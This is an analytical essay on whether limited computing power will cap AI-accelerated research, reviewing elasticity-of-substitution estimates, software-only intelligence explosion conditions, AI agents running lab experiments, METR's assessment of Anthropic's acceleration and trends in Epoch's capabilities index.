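Researchers who lack the chips to run ten experiments and see what works can instead think harder about which one to run. If computing power and researchers can easily replace each other, adding more of either speeds up research even when the other is scarce. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, to measure how easily one can replace the other.

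Whitfill and Wu use the standard formula for a constant elasticity:

F = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is the effective research effort, K is research compute, L is the labor of human or AI researchers, and γ is the weight given to compute. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a lab minimizing its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labor by σ percent. Compute and labor are substitutes if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1 they are complements, so each is of limited use without more of the other. If σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

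The table shows how research effort grows for a lab that starts with one unit of each and gives them equal weight:

| Change | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the compute, same labor | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100 times the compute, same labor | 2.0× | 10× | 30× |
| 10 times both | 10× | 10× | 10× |

With σ at 0.5, ten times the compute multiplies the lab's effort by 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1.8. Adding more chips can never more than double its effort, because researchers become the bottleneck. With σ at 2, the same increase multiplies effort by (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)² = 4.3, and effort can keep growing without limit as the lab adds chips. Because the weights are equal, the results are the same for a lab that adds researchers but no chips.

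To get from effort to progress, Whitfill and Wu use a second equation:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the lab's algorithms, θ is a constant, and the exponent λ is the penalty for duplicated work described above. As algorithms improve, proportional improvements get easier to find if the exponent φ is above 1 and harder if it is below 1.

These equations matter most for a future in which AI can do all of a researcher's work. Better algorithms would let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would find still better algorithms. This could produce explosive progress without new hardware, often called a software-only intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion happens when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute caps research effort, and an explosion requires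 φ alone to be greater than 1. They find that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using 27 data points from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one lab in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over that period, so Whitfill and Wu could see how strongly the labs shifted from researchers to computing power.

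The labs shifted a lot, which gives a σ of 2.58. On this evidence, compute and researchers are good substitutes.

But a lab may care about how many frontier experiments it can run rather than how much computation it can do. Frontier models grew so fast that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages, even as computation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, hiring more researchers achieves nothing unless the number of frontier experiments rises too.

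They repeated the estimates with different data:

| Data | σ for compute | σ for frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All four labs, 2014–2024 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The first version's estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which would make compute and labor mild complements, so it doesn't fit Whitfill and Wu's description of the results as qualitatively similar in every case. Calculating prices differently is enough to change whether the estimate implies complements or substitutes.

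The estimates of research compute are an even bigger problem. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's research spending in 2024 at a third of its training spending, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on the final runs of released models. An error that stayed the same throughout would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over time would.

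For the frontier version, using a fixed ratio means assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so the estimate depends almost entirely on changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

Neither version is convincing. The first has better data, but it assumes that researchers need no more compute when frontier models get larger, which doesn't fit the experience of companies like Magic. Adding training compute to the calculation also lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero, when it should have left σ unchanged if that assumption were right. The second is more realistic about what labs need, but it has no real data on how many frontier experiments they ran.

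### Will computing power hold AI researchers back?

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that a shortage of compute is less of an obstacle than the formula implies. As algorithms improve, the same chips can run more experiments at a given level of ability. Davidson also doubts that estimates from ordinary conditions apply to a lab with thousands of times as many researchers, who could reorganize their work to need less compute.

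In Whitfill and Wu's frontier model, the number of experiments a lab can run at the frontier stays the same as algorithms improve, because better algorithms make its experiments and its final run more powerful by the same factor. This conflicts with the point about experiments needing less compute. The disagreement is over whether researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed ability or have to test each idea on models close to the latest frontier.

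People also disagree about whether better experiments could make up for limited compute. With more researchers, labs could choose their tests more carefully or use small tests to plan large ones. Those who expect compute to hold progress back reply that even a carefully chosen idea eventually needs a trial that uses a lot of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does not settle the dispute, because its model does not treat training or experimental compute as a possible bottleneck.

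Even if compute sets a ceiling, progress could speed up a good deal before reaching it. If σ is 0.5, a lab with ten times as many AI researchers and the same chips gets 1.8 times the research effort. That would be a large change for the field, but far short of an intelligence explosion.

### AI agents that run experiments

AI agents now do much of the work around training runs, which should help labs make use of faster hardware. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. Those who ran experiments were running more of them on average than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

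OpenAI's figures don't show how much of that increase came from the agents. The company says its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, and it expects compute to become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. People still choose research priorities, and agents often need help. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

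AI agents seem to have removed some delays. Attendance fell in 2026 at the help sessions that several OpenAI teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers used to spend hours waiting for a colleague to find a bug, and faster chips would not have shortened that wait.

OpenAI's second report on research acceleration, published in November, estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, twice the share in March. The results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference. Agents are therefore well suited to monitoring a growing number of experiments, but a lab cannot yet hand over all its engineering to them.

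The tasks that agents can do reliably are much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's figures with forecasts based on benchmarks. For September, the benchmarks implied that the best AI could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. When Naam matched the benchmark estimate to the model OpenAI was using, the gap was still 33-fold. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful for research if someone can quickly spot the failures, but an agent that is reliable only on 12-minute tasks is far from able to run a research project.

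The company Prime Intellect tested agents on research itself. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 attempts by 18 models to improve the optimizer in a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, without human help. The starting score was 3,290 and the human record was 2,600, with lower scores being better. The table shows how much of the gap some of the models closed in their best attempts:

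| Model | Experiments | Days | Gap closed in 24 hours | Gap closed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 811 | 8.7 | 41% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 292 | 2.9 | 36% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 427 | 3.0 | 16% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 963 | 6.1 | 19% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 213 | 2.0 | 25% | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 489 | 3.7 | 7% | 8% |

Among all 18 models, those that ran more experiments usually got better results, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The extra experiments may not have caused the progress, because an agent that keeps finding improvements also has more reason to continue. Some attempts were also still running.

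Agents differed far more in how much progress they made per experiment. Opus 5 closed about 18 percentage points of the gap per 100 experiments, while Muse Spark 1.1 closed fewer than two. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than three times as many experiments as Opus 5 but made less progress. Better judgment can replace many experiments in this setting, which supports the view that researchers and compute are substitutes. But these experiments train very small models, and nobody has published a similar comparison at frontier scale.

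Fable 5's returns also diminished. It closed 41% of the gap on the first day and needed almost eight more days to close another 41%. Twice as many experiments might not have been enough to reach the human record.

### A faster pace at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of a lab's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to interview employees and study internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

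That figure comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. If that is right, Anthropic sped up mainly because it had more research labor.

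Readers cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli offers a rival explanation, arguing that research compute accounts for much of Anthropic's acceleration. The two views are partly compatible, since a lab can run many more experiments without making its training runs grow any faster.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. This is some evidence that compute does not tightly limit progress, but Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. A lab whose supply of experiments is growing that fast would not notice a limit that appears only when the supply stops growing.

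### The trend in Epoch's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a single scale to compare models tested on different benchmarks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Among models without reasoning, the highest score rose about 6 points a year, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI found that the highest score among all models has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

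Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress had really sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. For three of the measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

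Those three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, based on machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of those tasks and cannot use outside tools, and labs have not focused their training on such conditions. The speed-up may therefore be smaller for work that is hard to grade.

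The index cannot show how much of the break in the trend came from faster training. Clusters had already been growing quickly for years, so hardware alone is unlikely to explain a sudden break. Around the same time, labs also began using much more reinforcement learning, letting models reason in writing, and using more computation for each answer.

DeepSeek's models show how much a change of method can matter. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024. DeepSeek-R1, released less than a month later and built on the same pretrained model, scored 139.7. The extra post-training added 6.6 points, more than a year's progress at the earlier rate. GPT-5 likewise scored 12.4 points higher than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably trained it with less computation.

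The date of the break is uncertain too. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated a 90% acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The index has few record-setting models and wide margins of error, so a change in it can't be dated precisely enough to link it to a particular cause.

Faster hardware may still have played an important indirect part. Researchers had to discover how to train reasoning models, and labs with more chips could try more approaches. Measuring that effect would require comparing labs with similar staff and methods but different amounts of compute for experiments. Becker (2025) points out in *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity* that "compute" in a forecast can mean research spending, experimental compute or training compute. All three have grown together, so a chart of progress against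 any one of them looks much the same, and the available totals are little help in isolating the effect of experimental compute.

### Have longer tasks slowed progress?

Reinforcement learning may well become less productive as models improve, because better models need longer tasks to learn from. If tasks become eight times as long while the lab's computing power triples, the lab can run only three-eighths as many attempts, and each takes longer.

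The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why training on longer tasks had not slowed AI progress more. Goedecke's May 2026 reply, *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, suggests that labs may be getting much more out of the same amount of computation by fixing mistakes. One example is a story that OpenAI's first attempt at training GPT-4 added up many small values in 16-bit numbers, where rounding can ruin a large sum. A lab may gain more from fixing an error like that than it loses to longer tasks.

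Goedecke also argues that a model can become more useful without a matching increase in training if it learns to keep working on a problem or to use its tools better. When some models failed at long puzzles in an Apple study, Goedecke interpreted their answers as showing that they had given up on writing out hundreds of steps, though they could have written a program to do it.

These explanations are plausible, but Goedecke does not measure how much each one matters, and doubts that anyone can tell whether progress has slowed. Epoch's index allows a rough check. The highest score by a reasoning model rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026. The rate was 14.8 points a year in the first period and 14.9 in the second, so there is no sign of a slowdown on these benchmarks.

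Longer tasks may still be slowing progress, since the tenfold growth in post-training every four months that Epoch AI described could easily have made up for their effect. Once that growth ends, longer tasks will have to compete for computing power that grows only as fast as the lab's fleet of chips.
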